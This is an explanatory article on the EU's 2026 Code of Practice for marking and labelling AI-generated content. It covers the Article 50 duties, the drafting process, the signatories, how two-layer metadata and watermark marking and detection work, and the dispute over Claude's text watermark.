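# The EU Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content

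## What the law requires, how the Code was drafted and what signing it does

The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content is a voluntary document that the European Commission published on 10 June 2026. It describes practical steps organisations can take to meet some of the transparency duties in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. Six independent experts wrote it in a process organised by the European AI Office, the Commission's department for AI. The duties are in Article 50 of the Act and began to apply on 2 August 2026. The law firm Morais Leitão points out that they bind an organisation whether or not it adheres to the Code.

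The Code has two sections. Section 1 covers how makers of generative AI systems should mark their output so that software can detect it. Section 2 covers how organisations that use such systems should label deepfakes and certain texts.

### Marking by providers, labelling by deployers

Under the Act, a provider is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. A company that sells an image generator is a provider, and an advertising agency that makes a campaign with it is a deployer. Someone who uses it to make a birthday card for a friend is neither. A firm that builds a system and also publishes with it is both. The Act also covers providers based outside the EU that place systems on the EU market, according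 to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to ensure that the output carries a machine-readable mark, which may be invisible to people, and that others can detect it as artificially generated or manipulated. The provider's technical solution must be effective, reliable, robust and able to work with other companies' systems (interoperable), but only "as far as this is technically feasible", with allowance for the kind of content, the cost and the state of the art. Much of the later argument about watermarks is about that qualification. The duty does not apply to the extent that a system performs "an assistive function for standard editing" or leaves the user's input substantially unaltered, nor where the law authorises the use to detect or prosecute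 crime, according to the wording quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

Paragraph 4 requires deployers to tell people that a deepfake is artificial. A deepfake is a picture, sound recording or video that AI has made or altered, that closely resembles an existing person, thing, place, entity or event, and that people would wrongly take to be authentic. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's New AI Code of Practice Means for Labeling Deepfakes* points out that the duty also covers harmless and lawful deepfakes. Deployers must also disclose AI-generated or manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The requirements are lighter for art and satire, and text under human review and editorial responsibility is exempt.

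Under paragraph 5, the information given to people must be clear and distinguishable, reach them no later than their first exposure to the content, and meet accessibility requirements.

Marking and labelling often come apart. A cartoon dragon from an image generator needs a mark, because paragraph 2 covers synthetic images of any kind, but nobody would take it for a real event, so it needs no label. A realistic fake video of a minister resigning needs both: the mark from the company whose system made it, and the visible notice from whoever publishes it professionally. (Article 50 also requires that people know when they are talking to a chatbot. The Code leaves that duty aside.)

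The Commission's Guidelines on Article 50, a separate document from the Code, explain which organisations these paragraphs cover. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a page of questions and answers, the Guidelines interpret the law and fix its scope, while the Code supplies practical measures. The Commission was still finalising the Guidelines when it released the Code in June, and the final version was out by 30 July, the date of Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026). The first organisations to consider signing therefore had only draft Guidelines to help them judge whether the law covered them.

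### From consultation to final text

The AI Office began the drafting process in September 2025 with a public consultation and a call for organisations that wanted to take part. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board adopted Code of Practice* dates the call to 4 September. A kick-off plenary followed on 5 November. The same day, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Experts named to lead EU generative AI code of practice* that the Office had appointed the experts to lead the drafting in two working groups.

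Working group 1, whose leaders came from technology, wrote the rules on marking and detection. Kalina Bontcheva chaired it, with Christian Riess and Dino Pedreschi as vice-chairs. A postdoctoral researcher and a PhD student in computer science helped Pedreschi, according to the University of Pisa's *EU AI Office Names Dino Pedreschi Vice-Chair of Working Group 1*. Working group 2, led by experts in media studies and law, wrote the rules on labelling. Anja Bechmann chaired it, with Madalina Botan and Giovanni De Gregorio as vice-chairs. Católica Law's *The Code of Practice for the Transparency of GenAI Content* (2026) identifies De Gregorio as the school's vice-dean.

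Besides these six, the European Commission counts over 187 participants from industry, academia, civil society, rightsholders and the member states. The member states took part through the AI Board, where national governments coordinate on the Act. There were also external observers, and the Commission took written feedback on the drafts from both participants and observers. Members of the European Parliament were involved separately through a working group of two committees that monitors how the Act is put into practice.

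The first workshops took place on 17 and 18 November 2025. According to the European Commission's *First working groups convened to advance Code of Practice* (2025), the session on marking covered feasibility, standards and whether different companies' techniques could work together. The session on labelling was more contentious. Participants debated how to treat content made only partly by AI, whether non-deceptive uses deserved an exception, and whether too many notices would tire people out, a concern that persisted.

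The chairs released the first draft on 17 December 2025. It was the most prescriptive version, with a taxonomy that separated AI-generated from AI-assisted content. But the chairs presented it as only "a foundation for further refinement" in the European Commission's *First draft of the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2025). A survey, stakeholder meetings and another set of workshops followed in January.

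The second draft, of 5 March 2026, was less strict. The drafters cut and merged measures, made some of them optional and dropped the taxonomy. The European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice* (2026) describes these changes as simplifying the Code and lightening the compliance burden, though a civil society group that wanted the stricter version might describe them differently. Participants and observers had until 30 March to comment. A third round of meetings took place in May. Judging by the headline of CADE's *EU AI transparency code enters final drafting stage*, deepfake labels and watermarking were still in dispute then.

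The final text of 10 June 2026 explicitly distinguishes what signatories must do from what they may do. In Section 1, "will" introduces a mandatory measure, while "encouraged" and "may" introduce voluntary ones, and five of the section's seventeen measures have "optional" in their headings. The AI Office is to review the Code at least every two years.

### The deadlines and the Digital Omnibus

Companies had less than eight weeks between the final Code and the date on which Article 50 began to apply. The Digital Omnibus, a regulation that amended the AI Act and moved several of its deadlines, gave them some relief. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, while the working groups were holding their first workshops. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), nine days before the deadline it changed.

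The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) made a narrow change to Article 50. It gave providers whose generative systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty, so that they could adapt without disrupting the market. The Commission had proposed a six-month grace period ending on 2 February 2027, but Parliament and the Council cut it to four months.

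A system launched in August or later got no grace period and had to mark its output from the first day. Deployers got none either, so the labelling duty applied in full from 2 August, even to content from older systems whose providers had not yet started marking. For four months, an agency could therefore have to label a deepfake that carried no machine-readable mark. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* confirms that nobody has to mark or label output that was already available before 2 August.

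### What a signature is worth

To sign, a senior executive with authority to bind the organisation completes a form and emails it to the AI Office. The organisation can sign Section 1, Section 2 or both, but must accept every commitment in a section it signs. It can withdraw later by sending a letter from an executive of the same rank. Companies that only make AI models, or that sell marking and detection tools, may also sign Section 1, although paragraph 2 does not bind them directly. This is meant to let a small firm building on someone else's model rely on marking that already meets the Code.

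Signing the Code has its full legal value only if the Code is found adequate. Without that finding, the European Commission says, adherence "will not have the same legal and supervisory value". Early signatures were conditional on it. On 8 July 2026 the Commission issued an opinion that the Code was adequate, and on 9 July the AI Board reached the same conclusion. When any authority in the Union asks how they comply, signatories can now point to the Code, and the authority will focus on whether they are following it.

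The Omnibus has since changed the procedure. The Commission now makes a single assessment, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. It can no longer approve a code by implementing act, which would have given the code general validity across the EU. If it finds a code inadequate, it may still write common rules itself.

Adequacy does not guarantee that a company following the Code complies with the law. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) states on the first page of Section 1 that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council describe such codes as having "limited legal effect" and rule out a presumption of conformity. Manufacturers get that presumption when they follow a harmonised European standard, and authorities then treat the product as compliant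 unless they can show that it is not. Signatories do not get it, so a regulator could accept that a company had followed the Code faithfully and still conclude that its marks were too weak for paragraph 2.

This caveat matters in practice because many of the Code's measures set goals and leave the method open. For example, signatories have to achieve "a high level of reliability", but they measure it with their own tests until recognised benchmarks exist. People can reasonably disagree about whether a given result is good enough. Each signatory must keep documentation of how it carried out each measure and, on a reasoned request, give the authority that documentation and access to its marking and detection tools.

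Signing probably also has a drawback that the Commission does not dwell on in its material. Bontcheva and colleagues define the "will" measures in Section 1 as those a signatory needs to meet to comply with Article 50 itself. A signatory that skips one has therefore more or less conceded in advance that it does not comply. The Commission says the Code adds nothing to the Act, but that is true only if every "will" measure was already implicit in paragraph 2 of Article 50. Some of the measures are quite specific. For example, the Code requires two layers of marking for most media, which the Act never mentions. The drafters soften this by letting signatories use a different technique if they can prove that it works as well.

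Organisations that don't sign the Code break no rule, but they must still satisfy Article 50 by "other adequate means" and be ready to explain and document how their measures do that. The European Commission warns that they may have to carry out a gap analysis, comparing their measures with those in the Code, and that they may receive more requests for information. So even companies that reject the Code are likely to be assessed against it. This may be tolerable for a large company with its own lawyers and its own watermark, but for a small one, writing an independent justification is probably more work than following the Code.

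The nearest precedent is the General-Purpose AI Code of 2025, which covers different articles of the Act. According to the European Commission, its chapters help providers of AI models comply with Articles 53 and 55. Neither code gives a presumption of conformity. Article 53(4) expressly lets model providers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance, but Article 50 has no such provision, and reliance on the transparency Code rests on the adequacy finding.

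### Who enforces, and the fines

National market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that check compliance with the AI Act, enforce Article 50 by default. The Omnibus moved a large share of the important cases to the AI Office, which now has exclusive competence over two groups of systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model where the same company or corporate group develops both the model and the system. The second is systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act. Exceptions include systems that law enforcement bodies provide and AI in regulated products. The new powers began to apply on 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

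On this reading, the AI Office supervises ChatGPT, because OpenAI makes both the model and the product. A studio that sells an illustration tool built on a licensed model answers to a national authority. So does a newspaper that publishes content made with ChatGPT, because the Office can supervise deployers only when they are also the provider or belong to the same group. Enforcement will therefore divide largely along the lines of the Code's two sections. The Office will police most of the marking by the biggest AI companies, and national authorities will police nearly all of the labelling. Enforcement is more likely to be uneven for labelling, because many authorities have to apply the same wording to newsrooms, agencies and public bodies.

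The AI Office can open an investigation on its own initiative or after a complaint. It can demand information, inspect premises and order changes. If a company offers commitments during the proceedings, the Office may make them binding and close the case. A national authority that suspects a breach by a company under the Office's supervision can ask the Office to investigate. The Office must reply within four months and give reasons if it declines.

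Breaches of the marking duty carry fines of up to EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky notes that the lower of the two applies to small and medium-sized companies and to the somewhat larger "small mid-caps". A start-up with a turnover of EUR 2 million therefore risks a fine of up to EUR 60,000, while a company with a turnover of EUR 100 billion risks up to EUR 3 billion. The AI Office can add periodic penalties to force a company to cooperate or to carry out a decision. All of these sanctions arise under the Act, and a company does not incur them merely by declining to sign the Code.

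### The signatories

About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July 2026, and about half of them were small, recently founded companies. By 18 November the European Commission listed 266 signatories. Of these, 103 had signed Section 1 and 219 had signed Section 2, including 56 that had signed both.

The Section 1 names include most of the best-known model developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, along with Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Cohere and the video company Synthesia. Meta is on the list even though it refused to sign the General-Purpose AI Code a year earlier, as Engadget's *Google will sign EU's AI Code of Practice* reported. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI appear under Section 1 only.

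The signatories to Section 2 are more varied. They include Lufthansa, Bulgari, Iberdrola and Getty Images, several Lithuanian and Greek news sites, the National Bank of Romania, the European Court of Auditors, and many small consultancies and agencies. The total of 219 slightly overstates the Code's reach, because fourteen entries are national offices of two advertising firms, McCann and Universal Media.

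Google signed the Code despite having reservations about it, and announced its signature on 24 July in a post by its head of government affairs for the EU institutions. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Massin (2026) supports transparency in general but objects that adding regulatory complexity while the technology is still evolving could work against Europe's own aims of competitiveness and simplification. Massin also fears that overlapping labels and legal disclosures will make it harder for people to find the context they need. Google has an obvious interest in lighter rules, but participants in the first workshops had raised the same concern about labels eight months earlier, and it deserves an answer.

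The Commission has invited signatories to join two task forces, which it planned to launch in September 2026, to share good practice and advance the technology. The November list did not include several large companies: Adobe, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, Midjourney, Stability AI and xAI. These companies may still mark their output. Massin names Apple and ElevenLabs among the companies working with Google to spread its SynthID watermark.

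## What providers must do to mark AI output and make it detectable

A provider first has to work out which of its system's outputs need a mark. The Code leaves that to the Guidelines, which exclude more outputs than the wording of Article 50(2) might suggest.

### Output that needs no mark

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define standard editing as preparing existing content for publication or distribution without generating anything new. This includes spellchecking, noise reduction, minor cropping, red-eye removal and blurring faces, as well as translating a text or turning a black-and-white film into colour. An edit needs a mark if it materially changes the meaning, style or intent of the content, as summarising an article, replacing a face or removing a person from a photograph does.

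The exception applies to each output separately. A photo app that can both sharpen pictures and insert people into them must mark the pictures with inserted people, but not those it only sharpens. Some cases will be hard to classify, such as colouring a black-and-white portrait. The Commission lists adding colour to old images as a minor alteration and changing a person's skin colour as a substantial one, and colouring a portrait requires choosing a skin colour.

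Other material falls outside paragraph 2. The largest category is probably source code, including comments, so one of the main commercial uses of language models is exempt. Single words, image captions and messages that only machines read are also exempt. A film or games studio has to ensure that the finished product is marked, but not the intermediate versions. Strictly technical output that stays inside a company, such as an engineering design, can also go unmarked if there are safeguards against leaks.

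### Two layers of marking

Signatories will mark most other images, audio and video with both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. For example, a realistic picture of a flooded hospital ward made with a signatory's image generator would normally carry both.

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the content, like the date on a phone photograph. An image generator adds a record there that AI made the picture. It then typically computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the picture, and signs the record and the hash with a private key that only the provider holds. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the record and that nobody has since edited it or attached it to a different picture. Audio and video files can carry the same kind of record. Signatories must also time-stamp the record where the system knows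 the time, and keep the key secure, except where that is impossible, for example when the software runs on the user's own computer.

The watermark is in the content itself. In an image, software shifts the values of many pixels by amounts too small to see, in a pattern that a matching detector can recognise. In audio, the software makes inaudible changes to the sound samples, and in video it alters the frames. The European Commission says a video with sound needs marks in both the pictures and the soundtrack. The provider can add the watermark during generation or afterwards.

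The two techniques fail in different circumstances. Signed metadata can hold detailed information, and anyone can verify it with open tools, but it disappears when someone takes a screenshot or a website re-saves the file without it. A watermark can survive both, but it usually carries much less information, its detector can make mistakes, and often only the provider has the detector. Bontcheva and colleagues therefore concluded that, in most cases, no single technique yet meets all four legal requirements (effectiveness, interoperability, robustness and reliability), particularly for content that can spread online.

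The European Commission's Guidelines are less strict than the Code and accept a single technique if the overall solution meets the four requirements. A provider that does not sign the Code could try to show that its solution meets them with one technique.

The Code requires only one layer of marking in two situations. The first is free-form text, such as a chatbot's reply, which gets only a watermark because it has no file to hold metadata. If the text is shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, it needs no watermark either, because current techniques are too unreliable on short passages. Text in a PDF or Word file needs both layers, since the file can hold metadata. The second situation is output that stays within a physical product and mainly gives instructions, such as directions from a car's navigation system. This output needs only metadata, provided that technical measures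 stop users from exporting it.

The Code also encourages signatories, without requiring them, to record the system's name, the company behind it, the time of generation and the type of edit, and to offer users a button that adds a visible label. Signatories may add the model's version number. They may also use fingerprinting, which means keeping a short identifier of each output for later comparison, or logging, which means keeping a full copy, but they cannot rely on these methods alone.

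### Where C2PA and SynthID fit

Companies had tools for both layers before the Code existed. The main one for metadata is C2PA, an open standard from an industry coalition that Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. A C2PA record, called a manifest, contains statements about a file, such as which software created it and what edits followed. A hash ties the manifest to the content, and a certificate identifies who signed the manifest.

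The Code does not name C2PA, but the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, argues that C2PA is the only technology that meets the Code's terms for signed metadata. The IPTC has a stake in C2PA, since it maintains the vocabulary that C2PA manifests use to record that a file came from a generative model. Its reading is still plausible, because signatories must adopt "relevant established standards" for metadata, and it is hard to think of another standard as widely adopted.

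SynthID belongs to the watermark layer. Google DeepMind introduced it for images in 2023 and later extended it to audio, video and text. For images, one neural network embeds the pattern and another detects it. SynthID cannot satisfy the Code by itself because it supplies no signed record, but Google can combine it with C2PA, whose steering committee it joined in 2024. Interoperability is a harder requirement for SynthID to meet, because reading its image watermark requires Google's detector, while software from any developer can read a C2PA manifest. In November 2025, Google began letting ordinary users check images through its Gemini app.

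### Keeping marks in place

The flooded-ward picture now has a signed manifest and a watermark. If its creator puts it into another signatory's editing tool, that signatory will retain the existing metadata as far as is technically feasible and open standards make the metadata recognisable. The signatory may update or replace the metadata where accuracy requires it, for example after a further edit.

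Signatories will also forbid users, in their terms of use or documentation, from intentionally removing or tampering with metadata marks. For open-source systems, they need only tell users that leaving these marks intact is good practice. The March version of the ban covered all marks, but the final version covers only metadata, so the terms of use need not mention watermarks. The final code also adds a promise not to sell or promote tools meant to get around machine-readable marks, including watermarks.

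These obligations do not apply to a website that only hosts the picture. If the creator posts it on a forum that strips metadata from every upload to save space, the forum does not breach Article 50, because it is neither a provider nor a deployer. The European Commission encourages platforms to preserve marks, and the Code encourages signatories that run platforms to preserve metadata, but neither requires it. The signed manifest, the more informative of the two layers, therefore depends on platforms choosing to keep it.

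### A detector that outsiders can use

The European Commission treats marking and detection as two elements of one duty, so a provider that only marks its output does not comply. Signatories will supply a detection mechanism for each marking technique they use. They can release detection software, run an online service, or publish a specification that lets others build a detector. They may also use another company's detector, but they remain responsible for whether it works.

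Detection is normally free. A signatory with fewer than one million monthly users may charge a reasonable fee if its detector is costly to run and a single user sends a very large number of requests. Fees and volume limits can never apply to regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, trusted flaggers (bodies with official status for reporting illegal content), researchers, educational institutions or civil society organisations.

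Providers must give the general public access to a detector if the public might see the content, with two exceptions. A provider whose output stays within a professional setting can limit access to the people there. Providers can also limit detectors for watermarks in free-form text to verified experts, including journalists and researchers, because a weak result could mislead other users.

A journalist who finds the flooded-ward picture on the forum sees no metadata. She uploads it to the provider's detector, which finds the watermark. The result must be easy for a layperson to understand and, where feasible, show whether it is based on metadata, a watermark or something else. If she asks, she gets a digitally signed copy of the result to keep as evidence, with a hash of the picture, an identifier for the detector and the time. The provider must delete her upload immediately after the check.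 If the detector finds none of this provider's marks, the picture could still come from another company's system.

*Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) also proposed that detectors give a confidence level with their results, where feasible. The final text has no such requirement, which seems a loss for this kind of user.

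The European Commission interprets "first exposure" in paragraph 5 as the moment when someone opens the detector to verify the content. Read literally, the rule could require a notice on a forum as soon as an AI-generated picture appears there. The Commission's interpretation makes the duty workable for providers, who don't control where their output travels. It also means that readers who never think to check won't learn from marking alone that the content is AI-generated.

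### Testing against the four requirements

Signatories will test their marking and detection before launch and regularly afterwards, in conditions that resemble real use. They will judge the solution as a whole, so one layer can make up for another's weaknesses.

- **Effectiveness** is about people: can they access the detector's result and understand it? There is no numerical measure. Signatories may run studies with panels of users.
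- **Reliability** is accuracy on unaltered content. Signatories measure error rates on their own marked output and on other material, and check how accuracy varies with the length, size and subject of the content.
- **Robustness** is whether the marks still work after changes. The tests cover compression, screenshots, cropping, rotation, paraphrasing and even printing and re-scanning. Signatories will also assess plausible attacks, including attempts to remove a mark or copy it onto something else.
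- **Interoperability** is whether detection works across different companies' systems.

The Code sets no passing score for any of these. Bontcheva and colleagues had proposed in March that a company wanting to replace the two layers with another technique should justify the change using "independently verified benchmarks". The final version accepts the company's own tests for now, subject to review by the authorities. That is understandable, since nobody has written such benchmarks yet. But it lets companies choose the tests for their own products, and outside experts take part only if a signatory invites them.

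### Finding the right detector by February 2027

The journalist's check worked because she went to the right company. In practice she would have a picture with no metadata and dozens of possible generators. Fact-checkers currently have to upload an image to each provider's system by hand, as the IPTC points out. The Code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to put at least one of these solutions in place:

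- a standard access method, so that a shared tool can forward a query to the relevant detectors and interpret their answers;
- a "signpost", a publicly readable signal in the content that shows which detector to use;
- a joint detector run by a group of signatories and open to any other signatory, including small companies;
- another solution that achieves comparable interoperability.

With a signpost, the journalist's software would read the signal in the flooded-ward picture and go directly to the right detector. With a standard access method but no signposts, the software may have to send the picture to many companies, which is slower and undesirable if the picture is confidential. The Code partly addresses this problem: signatories using that method must avoid unnecessary traffic where a known signpost would identify the right detector.

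The March draft was more uniform. Every signatory would have added a second, publicly readable watermark to images, audio and video. This watermark would have identified the provider's detector and pointed to the metadata. Signatories would also have helped to build a single detection interface for the whole EU, if the Commission and the AI Board found it feasible. The final text keeps the public watermark only as the optional signpost. It drops the specific plan for an EU interface, and the nearest replacement is the joint detector that companies may set up themselves.

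The March design was clearly better for the journalist, who would have had one place to go. But it had technical drawbacks. Bontcheva and colleagues acknowledged that a public watermark "cannot provide security guarantees" and exempted it from the requirement to resist attacks. A second watermark could also interfere with the first, and the final Code requires that any interoperability solution leave other watermarks as robust as before. Under the final Code, companies can choose different approaches, and unless they coordinate, the journalist may still need several tools in February. Wider use of a shared watermark such as SynthID would help, because one detector could then cover several companies.

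### What else changed between the drafts

The first draft, of December 2025, put more responsibility for marking on the developers of underlying models. CADE's *EU publishes first draft Code of Practice on transparency for AI-generated content* says they were expected to build in marking at the model level. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025) adds that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and change, were to encode marks in the model's weights during training. From March onwards, model developers were only "encouraged" to mark. The chairs explained that they had made elements voluntary where these went beyond the Act, and paragraph 2 does address providers of systems, not of models. The practical burden moves to companies further down the chain, so a small firm whose model supplier does not watermark must add its own watermark or get one from a third party.

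Fingerprinting and logging are also optional in both later texts. Cooley reports that the first draft called for them "where necessary", given the service and the weaknesses of the other techniques. A stored fingerprint could have identified the flooded-ward picture even if heavy editing had destroyed its watermark, and logs would be especially useful for text. But a provider would have to keep some record of everything its users generate. Privacy was probably a good enough reason to make both techniques optional, and companies that keep such records must limit retention and give users control over what is stored.

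The first draft suggested that some model developers' detectors should also recognise unmarked synthetic content through forensic detection, which looks for signs of AI in the content itself. By June the drafters had judged the technique too immature to meet the legal requirements and left it as an option.

### European standards and the rules in China and California

Signed metadata is the only marking technique for which the drafters found interoperability standards ready to use. Signatories must adopt new standards as they emerge, but Europe's formal standards bodies have not yet produced one for watermarks. CEN and CENELEC develop standards for the AI Act through a joint committee, JTC 21, whose main task has been the requirements for high-risk systems. The standardisation request that the European Commission cites in the Guidelines concerns those systems, not marking. In July 2026 the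 Commission still described harmonised standards for detection as a future development. It regards companies' own detectors as a temporary solution until there is a secure common detector, ideally one that runs on the user's device.

Neither China nor California has an equivalent of the Code's two mandatory layers. China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require providers to put an implicit label in a file's metadata. They also require visible labels in many cases, but only encourage watermarks. California's SB 942 covers images, audio and video but not text, and requires providers with more than one million monthly users to embed a hidden disclosure and offer a free detector. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved the law's start from 1 January to 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. Both laws cover the forum in the example if it is large enough or otherwise within their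 scope. Chinese platforms must check uploads for implicit labels and tell users what they find. From 1 January 2027, AB 853 bars large platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data, where this is technically feasible.

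## Whether watermarks can do what the law asks

Marks must meet the four requirements of Article 50(2) only "as far as this is technically feasible", and people who commented on the Code disagree about what is feasible. Software companies say that text watermarks are too immature for a strict mandate. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, sees weak techniques as a reason to invest in better ones. Watermarks can probably identify most longer, unaltered content, but published tests suggest that someone determined to remove them can do so.

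### What industry asked for

In February, the business software association BSA (2026) responded to the first draft by asking the drafters to leave out source code and avoid unrealistic standards. In April, it asked them to exclude industrial and business-to-business uses and to put no obligations on developers of AI models. In May, Clifford Chance's *Making AI transparency work* (2026) questioned whether imperceptible watermarks were feasible and proportionate for every kind of content and every setting.

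Industry got much of what it asked for. Model developers have no duty to mark, the Guidelines exempt source code, and one layer of marking is enough for output that stays inside a physical product. The drafters also removed the March draft's statement that operational constraints "cannot be used to circumvent compliance". That gives companies more room to argue that a technique was too slow or too expensive. Industry did not get a general exemption for business-to-business products.

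In July, after the final Code was published, BSA and other industry groups turned to the Guidelines, arguing in a joint letter that multiple marks were disproportionate for lower-risk output. They also said that a company building on someone else's model can't watermark text unless it has access to the stage at which the model picks its words. The Code only encourages model developers to help with this, though Cooley suggests that commercial contracts may end up requiring it. In October, OpenAI opened its text watermark to developers who opt in through its programming interface, as Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*. The access problem is real, but it is probably shrinking for customers of the largest providers.

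### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, then picks the next one at random according to those probabilities. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple way to hide a signal in these choices. The software uses a secret key and the preceding token to select a subset of the vocabulary, and makes the tokens in that subset slightly more likely. The subset changes at every step, so a reader doesn't see the same words favoured throughout. Someone with the key can reconstruct the subset for each step and count how many of the text's tokens came from the subset for their step.

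Suppose the subset is always 25% of the vocabulary, and treat each word as one token. Unmarked text will contain about 25% subset words by chance. For a text of T words, of which g are subset words, the detector calculates

z = (g − 0.25T) / √(0.1875T)

The numerator is the number of subset words beyond what chance would produce. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation (0.1875 is 0.25 × 0.75). With a threshold of z = 4, the detector wrongly flags about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts.

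When the watermark raises the share of subset words to 48%, the detector easily catches a 200-word text but misses a 25-word one. It also misses two other 200-word texts in the table. One is a factual passage where the share reached only 35% because the model had few free choices. The other is a text in which a person replaced half of the words.

| Text | Subset words | z | Flagged at 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
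| 25 words, 48% | 12 | 2.7 | No |
| 200 words, 48% | 96 | 7.5 | Yes |
| 200 words, factual, 35% | 70 | 3.3 | No |
| 200 words, half replaced | 73 | 3.8 | No |

A lower threshold would catch the 25-word text, but about 1 in 100 unmarked texts of that length contain 12 or more subset words by chance. A teacher who checked 300 short answers would wrongly accuse about three students.

This is essentially why the Code treats text more lightly than images. An image has millions of pixel values that can carry a signal, while a paragraph has perhaps a hundred word choices, and grammar or fact dictates many of them. The March draft exempted "very short text" without giving a number. The final Code sets the minimum at 200 tokens. Bontcheva and colleagues expect "at least a basic level of reliability" at that length, and they expect the minimum to fall as methods improve. The permission to withhold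 text detectors from the general public lapses once more reliable detectors become the state of the art.

In the March draft, Bontcheva and colleagues also encouraged providers to let users download a signed certificate showing that a given text came from the provider's system. This measure is not in the final version. The certificates would only have helped with people who wanted to disclose their use of AI.

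### The argument over Claude's text

According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI dropped a plan to watermark ChatGPT's text in 2024, after a company survey found that almost 30% of users would use the product less. So the obstacle was at least partly commercial, because the only company to mark its text risked losing customers to competitors. A law that binds every provider removes most of that risk.

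Anthropic's plan drew the most attention when the law took effect. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported on 12 August that Claude models launched in the EU after 2 August would mark their text and files wherever in the world Anthropic offers them. Two days later, in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), Anthropic described the method and explained that it would mark output worldwide because it had no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. It was also working on adding the watermark to older models.

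The technology writer John Gruber called the watermark a perversion of writing. *AI text watermarking and quality loss* (Keyvan, 2026) quotes his view that a tool should not give up any clarity or quality to plant hidden clues about where a text came from. The argument has some force against the 2023 method, which pushes the model towards words it would otherwise have picked less often. Before Anthropic explained its approach, the United Nations University (UNU) had guessed that Claude would use a method of this kind.

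Claude's watermark, by contrast, leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and uses the key only to replace the source of the random number. It is a version of SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (*Nature*, 2024). Anthropic traces this family of methods to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. If "overcast" and "grey" both fit a sentence about the weather, chance would normally decide between them. With the watermark, the key and the preceding words decide, in a way that looks just as random to anyone without the key. The detector checks whether the word choices match those the key would have produced. The statistics are more complex than the count in the example above, but the evidence still builds up from choices between words that would fit. Short and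 factual passages offer few such choices, so they remain difficult to check.

Experiments have also tested whether watermarking affects quality. Google DeepMind served watermarked answers to part of Gemini's traffic and found no statistically significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings across nearly 20 million responses. In a separate controlled study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality either. Anthropic says its internal tests had the same result but has given no figures. A thumbs-up is a crude measure of prose, and a novelist might care about things these tests would miss. Still, for Gruber's claim to be right, something must make the text worse, and a different source of randomness doesn't seem to do that.

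Two of the Code's chairs also rejected the claim, according to a Euractiv report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). Bontcheva replied that quality suffers only in very short texts and that the drafters had discussed the 200-token threshold with major providers, and Pedreschi agreed.

A second complaint was about people who write their own text and use Claude to tidy it. Axios gave the example of a communications team whose press release, drafted by a person, comes back with an AI signature. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, objected that the watermark flags text the model has only proofread, which the Act exempts. Anthropic answers that the mark can attach only to words the model chose, so a few corrected commas will usually leave too little to detect. That is convincing for light proofreading but less so for heavier edits, since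 the company acknowledges that a detector can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. Translations carry the full watermark, although the Guidelines count translation as standard editing. Stan is therefore right that Anthropic marks more than the law requires. A school or employer that treats a positive result as proof that Claude wrote the text will sometimes be wrong.

By December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks. On six older ones, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes certain default settings. Anyone can check a file for Claude's metadata, but only selected businesses and eligible organisations, such as regulators, newsrooms and researchers, can use the text detector, a restriction the Code allows. Byrne (2026) reports in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*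 that Aaronson was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public still had no effective detection tools.

### How well marks survive

Researchers who attack watermarks usually succeed. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) tested a single attack against seven image watermarks, and even the most resistant scheme detected only 43% of the images afterwards. For text, *Revealing Weaknesses in Text Watermarking* (Cheng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reported success rates of nearly 100% against seven recent methods.

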